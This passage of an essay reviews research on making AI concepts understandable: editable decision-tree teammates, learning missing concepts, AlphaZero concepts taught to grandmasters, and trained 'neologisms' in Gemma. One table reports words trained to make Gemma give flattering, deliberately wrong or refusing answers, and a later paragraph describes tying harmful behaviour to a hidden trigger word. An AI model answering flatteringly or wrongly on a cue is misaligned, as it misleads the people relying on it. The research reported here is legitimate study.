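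Paleja and colleagues gave some players a way to do this. They trained teammates whose policies were small decision trees, and let players edit the trees between rounds. The trees had conditions such as what each cook was holding, and actions such as "get an onion". Players could change the conditions, the actions and the probability of each action, and could expand the tree to 16 endpoints. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to five groups of ten:

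| Teammate | Could the player see the tree? | Did the policy change between rounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Yes | Yes, the player edited it |
| Decision tree | Yes | Yes, the AI could retrain for five minutes |
| Decision tree | Yes | No |
| Decision tree | No | No |
| Neural network | – | No |

Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass things to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients were worth more, which rewarded sharing.

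In the kitchen with the barrier, editing did not help significantly. Players with the neural network had higher best scores than all four groups with trees, and no group improved significantly from the first round to the last. The editors' scores dropped after the first round and then began to recover. In the last two rounds, several editors outscored everyone in the neural-network group, so editing might have done better in a longer experiment.

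Editing was more useful in the open kitchen. The editors improved significantly over the four rounds, and their best scores were higher than those of players with fixed trees. Players with the neural network again did best on average, but their lead over the editors was not significant. Seeing a tree without being able to change it gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen, so the editors' advantage came from being able to change the tree.

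The people who edited trees also started with a weaker teammate. In tests with simulated partners, the original tree scored 315 in the kitchen with the barrier and 171 in the open one, while the network scored 403 and 295. The trees had only two and three endpoints after the researchers removed redundant parts. Editing seems to have made up for some of this disadvantage, but these results don't show whether people could improve a tree that was already as good as the network. All the groups in the open kitchen stayed well below the 408 points that two simple hand-written programs earned by sharing ingredients.

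People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in the open kitchen. The paper doesn't report this separately for the people who edited the tree, but it suggests that an editable tree would suit programmers better than most other people. Ratings of the editor's usability averaged 58 and ranged from below 35 to above 75. Most participants were engineering students, so people with other backgrounds might have found the editor even harder to use. Paleja and colleagues suggest that ordinary language might be an easier way to instruct the system.

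### When edits help and when they import mistakes

An edit is most likely to help when the user knows something the training data doesn't contain. More games against the same *Pong* opponent would not have taught the agent to watch the ball, because following the paddle worked just as well. The researchers could correct the agent because they knew which object mattered. The engineer sorting her email knows what belongs in a new folder before the program has any examples. In *Overcooked*, the player is the authority on which plan the team should follow.

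People have less of an advantage over data in setting thresholds. Participants in the CoExplain study recognised this and asked for help with numbers. It therefore makes sense for people to say which conditions matter and for training to adjust the values, as in CoExplain's cautious mode. But Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two modes, so their results don't show that this division works better than letting the system restructure the rules. The drop in *Boxing* also shows that experts can misjudge which conditions matter.

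Evidence that edits work on new cases is limited. The *Pong* repair is the most convincing example because it worked both in the normal game and when the opponent was hidden. *Overcooked* players tested every edit in a new round and quickly saw whether it had helped, but the kitchen and the human partner were always the same. In the CoExplain study, editing without help lowered accuracy on the part of the data that participants had not learned about.

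A sensible precaution is to run the old and new rules on stored cases and show the user a sample of the cases they decide differently. If an edit changes 100 decisions out of 1,000, the user needs to review only those 100, or some of them, to judge whether the edit does more good than harm. This would catch many mistakes, such as a radiologist's wrong belief about calcification, if the stored cases have reliable diagnoses.

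Stored cases are much less useful when two rules behave alike in all of them. Recordings of ordinary *Pong*, for example, contain almost no moments when the opponent's paddle and the ball are at very different heights. Testing the repair properly requires creating such moments, and the readable tree helped the researchers work out which ones.

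## What if people have no word for what the machine has learned?

The researchers who repaired the *Pong* agent could say what was wrong with it because their list of relations already included the distance between the two paddles. But an agent that learns from pixels can pick up a pattern that no one has listed.

Suppose a ball rolls back and forth along a corridor in the key-and-door world, and the agent learns to set off only when the ball is moving away. The interface has concepts for the ball's position but not its direction. It can leave the agent's waiting unexplained, or it can use the nearest concept it has and report that the agent waits when the ball is close. That report will often be right, but a user who believes it will be surprised when the agent sets off while the ball is close but rolling away.

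*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes machine knowledge, *M*, and human knowledge, *H*, as two overlapping sets. The user has to give the machine any concept that is only in *H*, and someone has to teach people any concept that is only in *M*. A concept that seems to be in both may still apply to slightly different cases for the machine than for people. Kambhampati and colleagues expect most concept lists to be incomplete, and they call adding concepts, teaching them and correcting mismatches *vocabulary reconciliation*.

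### Noticing that a word is missing

Sreedharan and colleagues' search reports a gap in its vocabulary when none of its concepts fits the evidence, but it misses the gap if a wrong concept happens to fit. Kambhampati and colleagues think this danger is greatest when the system is interpreting something without words, such as a demonstration by the user.

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple version of the game *Minecraft* as a test, and this game shows how the problem could happen. An agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area. Suppose the user demonstrates the plank route a few times, and the interface has a concept for "has a broken ladder" but none for "in the storage area". Every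 demonstration then fits the explanation that the user doesn't want a repaired ladder, so the system has no evidence that a concept is missing. The agent may later take a short cut through the storage area while carrying a plank.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has inferred. Suppose, using invented figures, that it gives a 10% probability to the possibility that the user cares about something it has no concept for. The user then makes several detours around the storage area while carrying a plank. If each detour has a probability of 20% under the repaired-ladder explanation and 50% under the unnamed one, the probability of the unnamed explanation rises to 63% after three detours and 92% after five, and the system should ask the user. If that probability had started at zero, no number of detours would have raised it. The precaution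 only works if the user does something that the existing concepts explain badly, so a few demonstrations of the plank route alone would not be enough.

### Asking the user for a concept

Once the system has identified "in the storage area" as a missing concept, it needs examples. It could ask the user to label random situations, but if the concept applies to 2% of them, the user would have to look at about 50 to find one positive example.

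PRESCA, a system built by Soni and colleagues, starts with a fact from the user, in this case that the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. The system can already recognise a broken ladder, so it finds moments when the agent acquires one and takes the situation just before, when the agent must have been in the storage area if the user is right. PRESCA also assumes that situations a few actions away are probably positive examples of the concept, and that most random situations are negative ones. The user checks the proposed examples, and the system trains a classifier on them. It then trains the agent to avoid situations the classifier labels positive, and keeps the concept for future users. Soni and colleagues report that this brought the agent's behaviour into line with the user's preference in *Minecraft*.

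The method depends on how closely the new concept is connected to one the system already has. If PRESCA could recognise only "has a ladder", a new ladder would not show that the agent had been in the storage area, because it might have used a plank. The system would have to learn "has a broken ladder" first.

The user also has to think of the right concept. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system could help by highlighting the parts of a scene that seem relevant. That might remind the user of the word.

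### When both sides use the same word differently

Kambhampati and colleagues mention correcting mismatched concepts but don't give a procedure. One reasonable approach would be to ask the user whether borderline cases, such as a cup a hand's width from a plate, count as "next to", and retrain the classifier for that concept on the answers. This makes sense when the user decides what the word should mean.

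People sometimes also need to know what the machine's version of a word covers. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest giving that version its own name. They mention a unit in an OpenAI network that researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity matched the sentiment of a text reasonably well. A name like "sentiment<sub>M</sub>" would remind people that the match is imperfect and that they still have to find out where it fails.

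They tried this with "good" by adding a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open language model from Google, and adjusting only the numbers that represent that word. To train it, they had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then used the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. But anyone who assumed that Gemma's "good" meant "accurate" would learn from the effusive recipe that it also rewards a certain style.

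### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess provides the best evidence about teaching people a concept they lack. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, while a search explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people didn't already have, as follows:

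1. They took a position and compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred line at least as high a score at every step: *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>, where *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the network's internal numbers after *t* moves of each line. Among the possible answers, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which keeps the concept simple.
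2. They searched for other positions in which the same weights favour AlphaZero's preferred line. These became the examples of the concept.
3. They tested whether the concept was *teachable*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the examples. It trained on some of the examples and took a test on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
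4. They tested whether the concept was *new* by trying to reconstruct *v* from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1% of those that were left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. The novelty test compares games rather than what players know, so a concept could pass even if grandmasters understand it but rarely get to use it.

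Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each player first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
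|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the result is less certain than the paper suggests. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the spread of the changes implies at least 0.3. The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think this less likely with players this strong.

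If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them without being given a name or description for them, and the researchers had trouble saying what the puzzles for a concept had in common. In two puzzles for one concept, White plays a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice. In one, White's bishop provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king, which later makes giving up the queen worthwhile. A grandmaster who called the idea behind the other puzzle "not natural" solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

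This somewhat weakens the case for symbols. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that raw examples demand too much effort from people, but here examples seem to have worked where the researchers had no adequate words. But these were some of the best chess players in the world, and they spent a long time on each puzzle. A player who has learned a concept this way also has no short way to explain it to someone else.

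### Training new words into language models

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words, or neologisms, would solve this problem. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin". Words can also be combined into new ones, such as "houseboat", which would be hard to arrive at if people had to describe a house from scratch every time. A useful word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to be worth reusing. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific.

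One objection is that people can always describe a new concept in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that the descriptions could be long and awkward. The reply is reasonable, but it shows only that our existing vocabulary makes understanding AI slow, not impossible, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested new words more thoroughly. The researchers trained a separate word for each of seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples per word and again leaving the rest of Gemma unchanged. They also asked Gemma what each word meant, then checked each reply by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect.

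The table shows how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal answers (0%) towards the training examples (100%). Another model wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's replies to a questionnaire.

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
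| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did almost as well as the new words, which supports the objection that existing vocabulary is enough if people use more of it. Single synonyms did much worse.

Some of Gemma's synonyms were also strange, such as "lack" for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same request, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, because it makes both models answer briefly but doesn't mean "brief" to people. Such a word is a bad symbol for an interface, since users will wrongly think they understand it.

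People already had words for all seven kinds of answer, so the results show that people can give a model a new word for a human concept, but not that a new word can give people a concept they lack. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, the researchers trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a property that people can't easily recognise. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The word gives users control without much understanding, because they could ask for this kind of answer without having any idea what it consists of.

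A word that a model learns in training doesn't have to be available to people. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) ties harmful behaviour to a new word during training, then removes the word so that users can't type it to bring the behaviour back.

### Do machines and people end up with the same concepts?

New words and lessons would matter less if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts on their own. AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will. A tree's leaves move constantly, but nearly any learner predicting what will be in the garden tomorrow can ignore the leaves and keep track of the tree. If the world determines which summaries are useful, very different learners should find similar ones.

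Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the related claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree about which things are similar. One way to measure this is to take captioned photographs, find each photograph's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and count how many photograph-caption pairs appear in both sets. For example, the models agree if they both place a dog on a beach near the same other dogs and beaches.

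Larger networks can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to measure the scores that arise by chance. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared from measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. Models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

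The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that it can remove the trend because of how it treats scores chosen as the highest across many layers of a network, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it in what they compare, as well as in whether they are local or global. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that models might agree because they share accidental correlations, and calls for evidence about how a system uses its representations in a task.

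Even perfect agreement between these models wouldn't show that they agree with people for the reason Wentworth gives. They learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they may have copied human categories instead of finding them independently.

AlphaZero is a better test because it was trained without human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from its internal numbers. This is probably the best evidence for convergence, although finding a concept in those numbers doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

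The evidence on the other side also comes from chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. But a network might also use a human concept early on to work out a good move and then discard it, as a person might forget the details of a calculation after getting the answer.

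Schut and colleagues give a rough idea of how much might be different. They counted the independent patterns that AlphaZero's network needs to represent positions from its own games and, separately, from grandmasters' games. In the two layers where they looked for new concepts, representing AlphaZero's games took about 5% and 3% more patterns. The count doesn't show how far the two sets of patterns overlap or how important the differences are, and a few extra concepts could account for much of AlphaZero's strength.

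Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. They seem right about where the gap begins, but that doesn't mean people can't close it. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn at least some of these concepts.

The chess results suggest that Kambhampati and colleagues' doubts are too strong for basic concepts, since a program with no human teachers seems to have found many of them. But the results also give little support to the hope that all of a superhuman system's concepts will be familiar. Keys and doors are probably easy cases, because anything that has to get through the door must keep track of them. The finer distinctions that make a machine better than people are the most likely to have no name.

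One set of symbols can therefore serve both machines and people only for the concepts they share, and even then the two may disagree about details. If the results of Gröger and colleagues also hold between machines and people, both will agree about typical cases of "close to the person" but may disagree about where "close" ends. This disagreement hardly matters when a robot explains why it slowed down, but it matters a great deal in a rule that forbids the robot to come close.

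A machine can use a pattern well without a name for it, as AlphaZero does, so a shared vocabulary for the remaining concepts will grow only where people find the patterns, name them and teach them to others.
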